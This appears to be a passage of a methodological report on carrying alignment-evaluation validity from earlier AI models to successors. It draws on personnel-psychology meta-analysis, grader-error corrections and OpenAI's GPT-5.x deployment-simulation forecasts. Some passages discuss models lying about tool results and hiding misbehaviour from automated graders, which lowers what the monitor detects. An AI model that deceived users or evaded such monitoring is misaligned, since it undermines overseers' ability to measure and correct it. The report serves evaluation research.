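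Schmidt and colleagues dealt with small sets by averaging the share of variance explained across many related analyses. They considered this fair for cognitive tests because the supposed differences between workplaces should have affected all the tests in much the same way. A developer with several alignment evaluations could try something similar, but if it has validated them all on the same five models, an unrepresentative choice of models would affect every analysis, and averaging would not correct for it.

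### Forecasting the sixth model

A developer cares less about the average validity than about the validity for the next model. A prediction interval gives a range that should contain it. A common version is

*r̄* ± *t* × √(residual variance + squared standard error of the mean)

where *t* is a multiplier that grows as the number of reference models shrinks. For a 95% interval it is 1.96 with a very large number of models and 3.18 with five. The standard error also grows, because five models locate the mean less precisely. The table gives the resulting intervals for the true validity on a sixth model.

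| Residual standard deviation | With a very large number of reference models | With five reference models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.29 to 0.65 |
| 0.15 | 0.18 to 0.77 | −0.08 to 1 |

If the developer accepts the zero as correct, the evaluation should be at least moderately useful on the sixth model. If the residual standard deviation is 0.15, the developer can't rule out from five models that the evaluation will be useless. The developer can't tell from the data in the example which row applies. The coefficient from a new study of 40 behaviours is even harder to predict, because it would have its own sampling error.

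Such intervals may also be too narrow. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) compared four statistical models for predicting a new study's result from earlier studies. With all four models, one type of 95% interval contained the new result less than 95% of the time. The forecasts became less accurate as the real differences between studies grew.

### Models are not separate studies

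In personnel psychology, each validation study usually has its own employees and supervisors. Reference models have much more in common, because a developer will probably test them on the same list of behaviours, label their outputs with the same grader and train later models partly on the same data as earlier ones.

Using one list of behaviours for all five models is enough to make the sampling formula overstate how much their coefficients should differ by chance. If the list happens to contain behaviours that are unusually easy to forecast, all five coefficients will be too high, but this shared error won't make them differ from one another. Suppose the sampling errors in the five coefficients correlate at 0.5. The variance between models expected from sampling error is then only 0.0077, which is 63% of the observed variance. The example now fails the 75% rule, with a residual standard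 deviation of 0.07. The standard error of the mean also rises from 0.056 to 0.096, as if the developer had fewer than two independent studies.

The usual formula for the effective number of studies is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*), where *k* is the actual number and *c* is the average correlation between them. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applied it to five language models that classified the same software packages. The average correlation between their answers was about 0.52, so the five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

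Other studies have found similar dependence between models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, though some answers may have leaked into the training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, but also between highly accurate models from different companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 among 15 small models, using measures that limit the influence of extreme questions, but could not show that models from the same family were more alike. It's therefore unsafe to assume that adding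 another company's models will make a pool independent.

These are all correlations between models' answers, and validity coefficients might be less alike. Hardy and Kim's *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) is more relevant because it compares models with an outside criterion. Sixteen models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, and the study compared their ratings with those of trained experts and with how much each teacher's pupils had learned. The models agreed with one another more than with the experts. Their ratings were often negatively related to learning, and combining the models' ratings made the match with learning worse. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error, so treating the 16 models as 16 independent studies would badly overestimate the amount of evidence.

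A shared grader is particularly hard to account for, because an error that raises every coefficient equally doesn't change the variance between models. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that when one company's models write an evaluation's tasks, play the users and judge the results, their shared biases make estimates of validity too high. A developer can reduce the risk by having several unrelated graders label the same outputs and varying the list of behaviours from one reference model to the next.

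Shared ancestry can sometimes help. If a developer's models all inherited a trait that makes the evaluation work well, a successor from the same lineage may inherit it too. The pooled estimate would then describe the successor better than it describes models in general. But the estimate may be wrong for the successor if the developer changes its training substantially, because five similar models provide no evidence about how validity varies between lineages.

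### Whether the new model belongs in the pool

The calculations so far all assume that the successor comes from the same population as the reference models. *Causally Interpretable Meta-Mediation Analysis With Missing At Random Mediator and Outcome Data* (2026) notes that such methods implicitly treat the available studies as a random sample from a hypothetical larger population. The assumption is questionable for employers, but one can at least imagine the population of offices that might use a clerical test. It's less clear what population five successive releases from one company would be randomly sampled from, since the company built each after learning from the previous one.

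The statistical version of this assumption is exchangeability, which means roughly that the order of the cases carries no information. Suppose the five coefficients in the example are in order of release: 0.62, 0.48, 0.55, 0.30, 0.41. Pooling would give the same result in any order. But a straight line fitted to the coefficients falls by 0.06 per release and reaches 0.29 for the sixth model, well below the pooled mean of 0.47. The decline is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance, but a developer with these figures would be unwise to forecast 0.47 without asking whether something about newer models makes the evaluation work less well.

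McDaniel (2007), in *Validity generalization as a test validation approach*, suggests that employers who want to rely on pooled studies ask whether the jobs, tests and performance measures in those studies are comparable to their own, whether the statistical corrections are defensible, and whether the pool contains enough studies. He also suggests asking whether the pooled studies are representative of all those that researchers have carried out. For AI, the answer depends partly on which studies are published. If developers mostly publish validation studies in which their evaluations did well, a pool of published results will overstate the validity that a new model's developer should expect.

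Defenders of pooling can reply that a local study also involves assumptions. A study of the successor in its first week may not describe the conversations it has six months later. The choice is usually between imperfect kinds of evidence, so it makes sense to use the pooled evidence while allowing that the successor may differ from the earlier models. Hierarchical statistical models can do this.

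### Hierarchical Bayesian pooling

A hierarchical model treats each reference model as having its own true validity and treats those validities as draws from a common distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *τ*. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009) describes the result as partial pooling, a compromise between assuming that every setting is the same and estimating each one separately. The estimate for a reference model is

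*w* × its own coefficient + (1 − *w*) × *μ*, where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + sampling variance)

If *τ* is 0.15 in the five-model example, *w* is 0.59. The estimate for the fourth model rises from 0.30 to 0.37, and the estimate for the first falls from 0.62 to 0.56. If *τ* is zero, every estimate equals the mean. For a successor with no data, the forecast is the whole common distribution, which the developer can update once results arrive.

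Brannick and Hall (2003), in *Validity Generalization from a Bayesian Perspective*, connect this approach with Schmidt and Hunter's procedure. The main practical difference is that Schmidt and Hunter's procedure produces a single estimate of *τ*, which is zero in the example, while a fully Bayesian analysis produces a range of plausible values. The Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values of *τ* are plausible before we see the data, and ends with the values that remain plausible afterwards.

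The choice of prior matters a great deal when there are only five models. Suppose the developer starts out thinking that *τ* is probably below 0.2 and almost certainly below 0.4 (formally, the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2). After seeing the five coefficients, the developer would still put the chance that *τ* exceeds 0.15 at about 18%. A sixth model would have a 90% chance of a validity above about 0.32, compared with 0.47 under the original procedure. Halving the scale of the prior lowers the 18% to about 6%, while starting with every value of *τ* up to 0.5 as equally plausible raises it to about 29%. The Bayesian method shows the remaining uncertainty, but it can't make five models more informative. The developer should report how the forecast changes under different priors.

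Evaluators have started to apply such models to AI, mainly to analyse test scores. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with repeated runs, tasks within subject areas and several AI models. The framework is designed partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and it can represent families of related AI models. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray applied hierarchical pooling to tests of resistance to attack. They grouped similar prompts so that near-duplicates would not count as independent evidence, which reduced the average error by 4% to 73%.

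In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026), also at the Institute, used hierarchical pooling to decide when an evaluation has collected enough data. In nine trial settings, the method would have cut the planned test runs by 57% to 97% while reaching equivalent conclusions. It keeps testing for longer when successes are very rare, to avoid missing them. The method requires exchangeable observations within each group, and Pilditch recommends presenting test items in random order. But an evaluator can't randomize the order in which a company released its models. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that hierarchical models gave more stable estimates than the alternatives tested, but are still rarely used in AI evaluation.

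These applications improve estimates of how a model performs on a test. To pool validity evidence, a developer would have to add outcomes from real use, extra levels for lineages, developers and graders, and data that connect those levels. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which fits a joint model to nine benchmarks for agents, points out that a prior can produce estimates for comparisons with little data but cannot replace a missing link between groups. If one grader labelled all of developer A's models and another labelled all of developer B's, no analysis of those labels could determine whether a difference came from the developers or the graders. Having both graders label some of the same models would provide the link.

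*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) shows how pooling can fail when sources share a bias. Its simulations combined repeated estimates from language models, each with its own persistent bias. When the pooling method ignored the biases, its 90% intervals contained the true value 70% of the time with one estimate per model and only 33% with ten, because the extra estimates narrowed the intervals without removing the biases. A hierarchical method given the size of the biases kept coverage at 90%, but when it had to estimate their size from only two groups, coverage fell from 86% to 68% as estimates were added. On real data, grouping by company did not prevent the failure either, because the bias was common to all of a company's models. A developer that has validated its evaluation only on its own models faces much the same problem. Adding a sixth or seventh release from the same lineage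 would narrow its interval without revealing an error that all the releases share.

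## Corrections, and a test whose validity fell in later studies

The five coefficients in the pooling example were raw correlations. Psychologists usually adjust them upward, because two problems with the data make a hiring test look less valid than it is. Supervisors' ratings of job performance are partly noise, and employers can study only the people they hired, whose test scores vary less than those of everyone who applied. The formulas that correct for these problems are simple, but each needs a number that researchers often have to guess. For one American test, changing the guesses altered the estimated validity more than adding 264 new studies did.

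### The two standard corrections

The correction for an unreliable criterion is

corrected validity = *r* / √(reliability of the criterion)

where *r* is the observed correlation. A correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.28 if supervisors' ratings have a reliability of 0.80, and 0.32 if their reliability is 0.60. The result estimates how well the test predicts performance itself, as opposed to one supervisor's noisy opinion of it. Psychologists don't make the same adjustment for noise in the test, because employers have to use the test as it is.

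Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, advise researchers to base the reliability figure on agreement between different raters, since the quirks of a single rater are the main source of error. They also warn that a researcher who picks the lower of two reliability estimates to be cautious will get the larger correction.

To correct for range restriction, researchers compare two standard deviations. Let *U* be the standard deviation of test scores among applicants, divided by the standard deviation among the employees in the study. If the employer chose people by their score on this test alone, then

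corrected validity = *U* × *r* / √(1 + *r*² × (*U*² − 1))

If the employees' scores vary 80% as much as the applicants', *U* is 1.25 and a correlation of 0.32 rises to 0.39. The formula assumes that performance has a straight-line relation to scores, with the same scatter around the line at every score. Other formulas cover the far more common case in which employers chose people partly or wholly on other grounds, but they also depend on this ratio.

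### The General Aptitude Test Battery

The US Employment Service used the General Aptitude Test Battery to match job seekers with work. The battery's tests combine into three scores, for cognitive, perceptual and psychomotor ability. John Hunter, Schmidt's collaborator, analysed 515 validity studies from 1945 to 1980 and estimated the corrected validity of the cognitive score at 0.47.

In 1989 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, re-examined the evidence in a chapter of its report on the test, *GATB Validities*. The committee had 264 further studies from the 1970s and 1980s, covering 38,521 workers, almost exactly as many as the older studies. The correlations in the newer studies were lower for all three scores.

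| Score | Mean observed validity, 515 older studies | Mean observed validity, 264 newer studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Perceptual | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Psychomotor | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The committee also disagreed with Hunter's corrections. He had assumed a reliability of 0.60 for supervisors' ratings, which raises each correlation by 29%. The studies could not show whether this was right, because in most of those that reported a reliability, the same supervisor had rated the same worker twice, typically about two weeks apart. The average reliability was 0.86, which was probably too high because supervisors could remember their first ratings. Only four studies included comparisons between different raters. The committee chose 0.80, which raises correlations by 12%.

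To correct for range restriction, Hunter had treated the whole American workforce as the applicant pool for every job. He estimated the spread of scores in the workforce by combining the workers from all the studies. On the cognitive score, this gave a standard deviation of 53.0, compared with 42.2 in the average study, a ratio of 0.80. But people tend to apply for jobs that suit them. When the committee combined studies separately within each of five job families, the standard deviations were between 45.6 and 49.7, and the ratios rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. The committee had no doubt that some restriction existed, but it made no correction because it had no data on actual applicants.

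With the newer studies and the smaller correction, the validity of the cognitive score was 0.22 instead of 0.47. Most of the difference came from the smaller correction. Applying the committee's 12% correction to the older studies raises their mean from 0.25 to 0.28, compared with the earlier figure of 0.47. The newer data account for the remaining difference, between 0.28 and 0.22.

### Explanations that failed

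The smaller step is more troubling for anyone relying on old validity evidence, because it did not result from a choice of formula. Chance doesn't plausibly explain it either. Judging by the spread of results within each set, the cognitive score's fall of 0.04 is about four times its standard error, and the other two falls are larger.

The committee compared the two sets of studies and found that neither the choice of criterion nor the mix of jobs explained the drop in average validity. Tests usually predict success in training better than performance on the job, but 83% of the studies in each set used job performance as the criterion. The newer set contained a different mix of jobs, but validity for job performance fell within every family of jobs that had enough data to judge. In the largest family, the cognitive score's validity fell from 0.27 to 0.21.

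The committee concluded that the racial makeup of the newer samples could have made at most a minor contribution to the fall in validity. Many of the newer studies were meant to provide data on Black workers, for whom the test had lower validity than for white workers. But white workers still outnumbered Black workers by about five to one in the newer studies that reported results by race, and the difference in validity between the two groups was much smaller than the fall. Greater range restriction, which lowers correlations, doesn't explain the fall either, because the newer samples were slightly less restricted than the older ones.

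Some defenders of the older results argued that researchers had rushed the newer studies and combined workers from many employers to get large enough samples. If one employer's "average" worker is another's "above average", combining them adds noise to the criterion. The committee used raw data from 174 studies to check the effect of combining employers. It calculated validity with the employers combined and then separately for each employer with at least ten workers, and the averages were essentially the same.

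The remaining explanations were speculative. Jobs may have come to need less manual skill, but this would explain only the decline in the psychomotor score's validity. If cognitive ability had become less important at work, the armed forces should have noticed a similar decline in the validity of their own test battery, and they had not. Something about how researchers ran the newer studies may have caused the drop, but the Employment Service had no written reports on them. The committee concluded that the drop "remains a mystery".

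In the older studies of the two job families with the most data, the validity of the perceptual and psychomotor scores was already declining over time, but the validity of the cognitive score was not. An analyst who checked for a trend before the newer results arrived would have been right to worry about the first two scores, but would have had no reason to expect the validity of the cognitive score to fall as well. A developer who finds no trend across five or six reference models has much weaker grounds for reassurance than that analyst had about the cognitive score.

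### What carried over and what did not

The committee still accepted the general thesis of validity generalization. In the newer studies, after correction for sampling error alone, the best score for each family of jobs had a 90% credibility value between 0.06 and 0.16 for job performance. The test was therefore still somewhat useful nearly everywhere, which is what Schmidt and his colleagues mainly claimed. Across all 755 studies, the committee estimated an average corrected validity of about 0.30, with about 90% of jobs between 0.20 and 0.40.

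But the older studies were a poor guide to how useful the test would be. Given the spread of validities in those studies and their average sample of about 75 workers, the pooling formulas imply that about 82% of settings had a true psychomotor validity above 0.13, which was the average in the newer studies. The committee therefore warned the Employment Service to be cautious in projecting old validities onto future jobs, and called for continuing studies, including studies of "the same job at different times".

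Hunter's pooled estimate did not hold up in later studies, even though it drew on hundreds of studies and tens of thousands of workers. Its standard errors reflected how precisely the earlier studies had measured validity, and they could not account for a change that affected most later studies at once. A developer's prediction interval for the next model has the same limitation.

### The dispute over range restriction

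In 2022, Sackett and three colleagues raised the committee's doubts about correcting for range restriction again, on a larger scale, arguing that most pooled analyses of hiring tests had overcorrected. Sackett and colleagues explained the following year that researchers can usually calculate *U* only in predictive studies, which test applicants and measure their performance later. About 80% of studies are concurrent, which means they test people who already work for the employer. Analysts had nevertheless applied the average correction from predictive studies to both kinds.

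This matters because employers rarely chose those current employees by the test in question. If an employer hired people by interview, and interview scores correlate with the test at 0.5 or less, then by the 2022 calculations the test scores of the people hired will vary nearly as much as those of the applicants, and there will be little to correct. When Sackett and his colleagues dropped the corrections they considered unjustified, the estimated validity of cognitive ability tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31. Structured interviews, at 0.42, replaced them as the best predictor. The new advice was "when in doubt, don't correct", according to a summary published by SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organizational psychologists.

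*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputed each step. It argued that an employer's basis for hiring could plausibly correlate with the test at as much as 0.90, that employers often hire 30% of applicants or fewer, and that the 2022 calculations understated the resulting range restriction. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) added that employees' scores on cognitive tests typically vary only about 70% as much as applicants' scores, and that large reviews had found similar validities in predictive and concurrent studies. When applicant data are missing, it proposed using the spread in national norms, reduced by about 10% because applicants for a particular job are more alike than the workforce as a whole.

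In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied that they support the correction when the necessary information is available. That information is usually missing, because most concurrent studies do not record how the employer originally chose the staff.

The two sides accept the same formulas but disagree about a ratio that few studies measured and that considerably affects the result. If the correlation after the reliability correction is 0.30, the fully corrected figure is 0.33 for a ratio of 0.90, 0.37 for 0.80 and 0.41 for 0.70. The *GATB Validities* committee had found no consistent difference between predictive and concurrent studies. This seems to favour Oh and his co-authors, but it is weak evidence for either side because the committee did not know whether employers in the predictive studies had used the test to choose staff. Sackett's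 group seems right that researchers should not borrow a correction from a different kind of study. But making no correction assumes that the ratio is 1, which is also a guess. Reporting the uncorrected figure together with the results for a plausible range of ratios would be more informative.

Newer data suggest that the dispute cannot explain the whole decline. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The mean observed validity was 0.16, or 0.22 after correction. Even if every study had a criterion reliability of 0.60 and a ratio of 0.70, correction would raise an observed 0.16 only to about 0.29, below the old 0.51.

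Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, examined 649 validity coefficients from four periods, for the General Aptitude Test Battery and another cognitive test, and also found a steep drop. They attribute it to rising education. Employers increasingly require degrees, so the people who apply for a given job have become more alike in cognitive ability, and a test can't predict much among people who barely differ. They conclude that many validity estimates "will eventually age out". Rising education may partly explain the drop reported in 1989, although it fits poorly with the committee's finding that scores varied slightly more in the newer samples than in the older ones.

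A test's measured validity also depends on the criterion. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites a US Army project in which cognitive ability correlated at 0.15 with a factor based on ratings by supervisors and peers, but at 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency, both corrected for range restriction. A low correlation with ratings may therefore reflect the ratings more than the test. In *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) maintain that the evidence still supports using these tests to select staff.

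### Applying the corrections to AI models

For an alignment evaluation, the criterion is usually a set of rates that a grader measured in real traffic. Running the same grader twice over the same traffic is like asking the same supervisor twice, in that the two sets of labels will agree closely but may contain the same mistakes. If repeat runs agree at 0.95 and two unrelated graders agree at 0.70, correcting for disagreement would raise the mean validity of 0.47 in the pooling example to 0.48 with the first figure and 0.56 with the second.

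The 0.56 is an estimate of how well the evaluation would predict perfectly labelled behaviour. The correction doesn't make the developer's forecasts of the observed rates any more accurate. It also assumes that errors in the criterion are unrelated to errors in the test. If one grader labels both, its mistakes may already have inflated the correlation, and dividing by the square root of the reliability inflates it further.

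Range restriction affects correlations across models, because developers can observe real use only of the models they release. They retrain or withhold candidates that behave badly in testing, so the released models probably have more similar scores than the candidates did. Suppose an evaluation correlates with misbehaviour at 0.60 across all candidates, and the released models' scores vary half as much. The correlation among the released models will be only about 0.35, and a developer who saw that figure might abandon a useful test.

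To recover the 0.60, the developer would need to know that *U* is 2. Assuming 1.25 would give a corrected figure of 0.42, and assuming 3 would give 0.75. An outside evaluator usually can't estimate *U*, because developers rarely publish scores for models they didn't release. A developer may have the scores but still has to decide which models count as candidates. If it includes early versions with no safety training, the spread becomes enormous, much as it did when Hunter counted the whole workforce as applicants for every job. It makes more sense to count only versions the developer would seriously have considered releasing, and to keep their scores for this purpose.

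Retraining also makes the formula doubtful. Unlike an employer who turns down an applicant, a developer that retrains a candidate model changes it, and may improve its score more than its behaviour. The relation between scores and misbehaviour may then differ between the released models and the original candidates. If it does, no value of *U* will convert one relation into the other.

Correlations across behaviours within a single model can instead be too high, because mixing very common and very rare behaviours raises them, as in the earlier table of three models. A developer who mainly wants to forecast rare behaviours should expect a lower correlation than the one for the whole list.

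Given so much uncertainty, it seems best to leave the correlation uncorrected for range restriction and say that it may be an underestimate. This is cautious for a validity coefficient because it avoids overstating the test's value. Leaving a rate of misbehaviour uncorrected may not be cautious, because if the grader misses many cases, the rate will make the model look safer than it is.

### Correcting a rate for the grader's mistakes

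Rates need a different correction, based on two properties of the grader. Sensitivity is the share of real misbehaviour that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it correctly leaves unflagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation between them and the measured rate:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

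Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, and the grader catches every case and has a specificity of 99.99%. The grader will also wrongly flag about 10 of the other 99,990 conversations, so the measured rate is about 20 per 100,000, twice the true rate. If its sensitivity is 80%, it flags 8 real cases and about 10 false ones, and the measured rate is about 18 per 100,000.

Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for a failure rate in a convenient form:

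true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. In the example, subtracting 10 from 18 and dividing by about 0.8 gives the true rate of 10. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes this correction for AI graders and estimates sensitivity and specificity from a separate calibration set.

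When misbehaviour is rare, it is hard to estimate specificity precisely enough. If the true specificity is 99.98% and the developer believes it is 99.99%, the measured rate will be 28 per 100,000 and the corrected rate 22.5, which is more than double the true rate. To estimate a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 20%, the developer would need around 100 false positives, and therefore about a million acceptable outputs with reliable human labels.

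Small calibration sets can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI grader to measure how often AI systems recommended items that were missing from a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the study estimated the grader's specificity from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

Having people check only the outputs that the grader flags takes much less work. In a million conversations there would be about 180 of these, and the reviewers would find that about 80 were real. This removes the false positives without any estimate of specificity. The measured rate also limits the false positive rate, since a grader cannot wrongly flag more outputs than it flags in total. Williams and colleagues measured extremist content at about 0.1 per 100,000 responses for one model, so their grader's specificity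 for that category must have been far above 99.99%. Measurements of such rare content are meaningful only with specificity that high. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lower limit of its method at about 1 case in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a grader with 99.99% specificity would raise 20 false alarms for every real case.

Checking flagged outputs doesn't reveal what the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined graders for AI agents that handle customers' transactions and found a sensitivity of about 0.2. If such a grader flags 10% of outputs and never raises a false alarm, the true defect rate is about 50%. The study presents this calculation as an illustration, because it measured sensitivity for types of defect rather than individual responses. It concludes more firmly that when a grader misses this much, a measured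 rate near zero reveals little about the true rate.

### When the grader's errors change with the model

Even a constant error doesn't cancel completely when a developer compares a successor with its predecessor, and the error may not be constant. In the invented figures below, rates are per 100,000 conversations, and the last column applies the correction using the old model's sensitivity and false-positive rate.

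| Model | True rate | Sensitivity | False positives | Measured rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 80% | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| Successor with twice the misbehaviour, same grader errors | 20 | 80% | 10 | 26 | 20 |
| Successor with the same misbehaviour, more false alarms | 10 | 80% | 30 | 38 | 35 |
| Successor with twice the misbehaviour, better hidden | 20 | 40% | 10 | 18 | 10 |

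If misbehaviour doubles while the grader's errors stay the same, the measured rate rises by a factor of only 1.44. A developer that counted only changes by a factor of at least 1.5, as Williams and colleagues did in their main test of direction, would ignore this increase. The correction solves this problem.

When the errors differ between models, the correction can make the estimate less accurate. A successor might discuss its instructions more openly, for instance, and so trigger more false alarms. The measured rate would double and the corrected rate would more than triple, even though misbehaviour had not changed. The last successor misbehaves twice as often as the old model, but its measured and corrected rates are the same as the old model's. Freezing the grader, as Williams and colleagues did, prevents the developer from introducing new errors by altering it, but does not guarantee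 that it works equally well on every model. They note that graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception, and that future models may reason less legibly. That would lower the grader's sensitivity.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data. Two AI graders judged whether answers to exam questions were correct, and Fiedler compared their verdicts with the answer key. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers. One grader scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, measured as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 is a useless grader and 1 is a perfect one. Its raw verdicts made Gemma look 12.7 points less accurate than Qwen. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, Gemma looked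 33 points less accurate, and the 95% interval for Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's was entirely below zero.

The correction magnified the mistake because it divides by that same quality score, and dividing by a small number enlarges any mismatch. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval from about −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful. A method that worked better starts from human labels on a sample of each model's own answers and uses the grader's verdicts on the remaining answers only to refine the estimate. It got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at about 15 points, three times the true figure.

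The comparison could be misleading even when checks found no problem. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and Fiedler could not show that either grader's quality differed between the models. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one grader and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Fiedler recommends that evaluators report the grader's error rates for each model and the difference between them, and weaken their claims when the grader does poorly.

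The better method is hard to apply to rare misbehaviour, because at a rate of 10 per 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain only one case. A developer can at least have people check the flagged outputs from both models. In the table's third row, only 8 of the successor's 38 flagged conversations would contain real misbehaviour, compared with 8 of 18 for the old model, so the reviewers would discover the extra false alarms. But for the successor that hides its misbehaviour better, they would find 8 real cases among 18 flagged conversations, the same as for the old model. To notice that change, the developer would need examples of the successor's misbehaviour found without the grader's help.

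## What happened when forecasts were carried from one GPT-5 model to the next

OpenAI has tested how well evidence from earlier models predicts the next model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT and compared the forecasts with about 700,000 real conversations. They also applied their method retrospectively to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, using about 200,000 conversations with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026, and all four models are "Thinking" versions, which reason before they reply.

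The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content that OpenAI forbids, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as misstating what a tool returned or claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

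1. The developer picks random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. The developer fixes the grader's instructions for every known behaviour, including any the audit has just found, and counts how often each occurs. Those rates are the forecasts.
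5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the two sets of rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to look up a museum's opening hours. GPT-5.4 receives the same conversation and writes its own answer. If it invents a search result, the grader counts that as lying about tools. The simulation covers only that one reply, so it misses anything that would have happened later in the conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

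Deployment simulation tests the new model itself, so it relies less on old evidence than reusing a validity coefficient from an earlier model does. It still assumes that people will send the new model much the same messages as they sent the old one, and that the simulated environment is a good substitute for the real one.

### The rival forecasts

The simulation had two rivals. One started from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Models fail these far more often than ordinary prompts. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the harassment prompts, for example, while its real rate of harassment was 63 per 100,000 replies. To turn test scores into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each behaviour:

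log(real rate) = *α* × log(failure rate on the test) + *β*

The forecast for GPT-5.4 combined its test score with values of *α* and *β* estimated from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This directly tests whether validity carries over, because it checks whether the relation between score and outcome in the three earlier models still holds in their successor. The test covers nine of the 20 behaviours.

The other competing method used GPT-5.2's actual rates as the forecasts for GPT-5.4, on the assumption that nothing would change. The table gives all three forecasts for each of the nine behaviours, per 100,000 replies.

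| Behaviour | Regression from test scores | Assuming no change | Deployment simulation | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 53.9 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 47.6 | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 18.6 | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 23.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 12.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 6.6 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
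| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The regression did well on violence and self-harm, but it was wrong by a factor of 16 on non-violent wrongdoing. The earlier models had failed between 8% and 16% of those test prompts, and GPT-5.4 failed none. The regression was therefore extrapolating far outside the range of its data, and it predicted a rate near zero in real use, where the rate hardly changed.

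The error on sexual content has a different cause. Among the three earlier models, those that failed more of the test prompts misbehaved less in real use, with a correlation of −0.99 on a log scale, so the fitted line sloped downwards. GPT-5.4 failed 6.7% of the prompts, up from 3.9% for GPT-5.2, and the regression therefore forecast a fall in the real rate, but the rate rose by about a quarter. A developer who read the higher failure rate as a warning would have been right. With only three models, a correlation that strong in either direction occurs by chance about one time in ten.

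On extremism, every model had passed every prompt, so the scores could not tell one model from another.

Across the nine behaviours, the median error was a factor of 1.9 for the regression, 1.5 for the simulation and 1.4 for assuming no change. A developer who carried over the relation between scores and outcomes would typically have made less accurate forecasts than one who ignored the new test scores and assumed no change. The result covers one successor and nine behaviours, and the regression was about as weak as such a method can be, because it fitted two unknowns to three points. Partial pooling across behaviours would have pulled the downward slope for sexual content towards the mostly upward slopes for the others, but it would have helped less with the perfect score on non-violent wrongdoing.

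A regression of this kind also depends on the test staying the same. For non-violent wrongdoing, Williams and colleagues used a failure rate of 16.3% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a failure rate of 1.0% for the same model in what appears to be the same category. OpenAI changes its prompts and graders over time and advises against comparing scores from different cards.

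### Forecasting the direction of change

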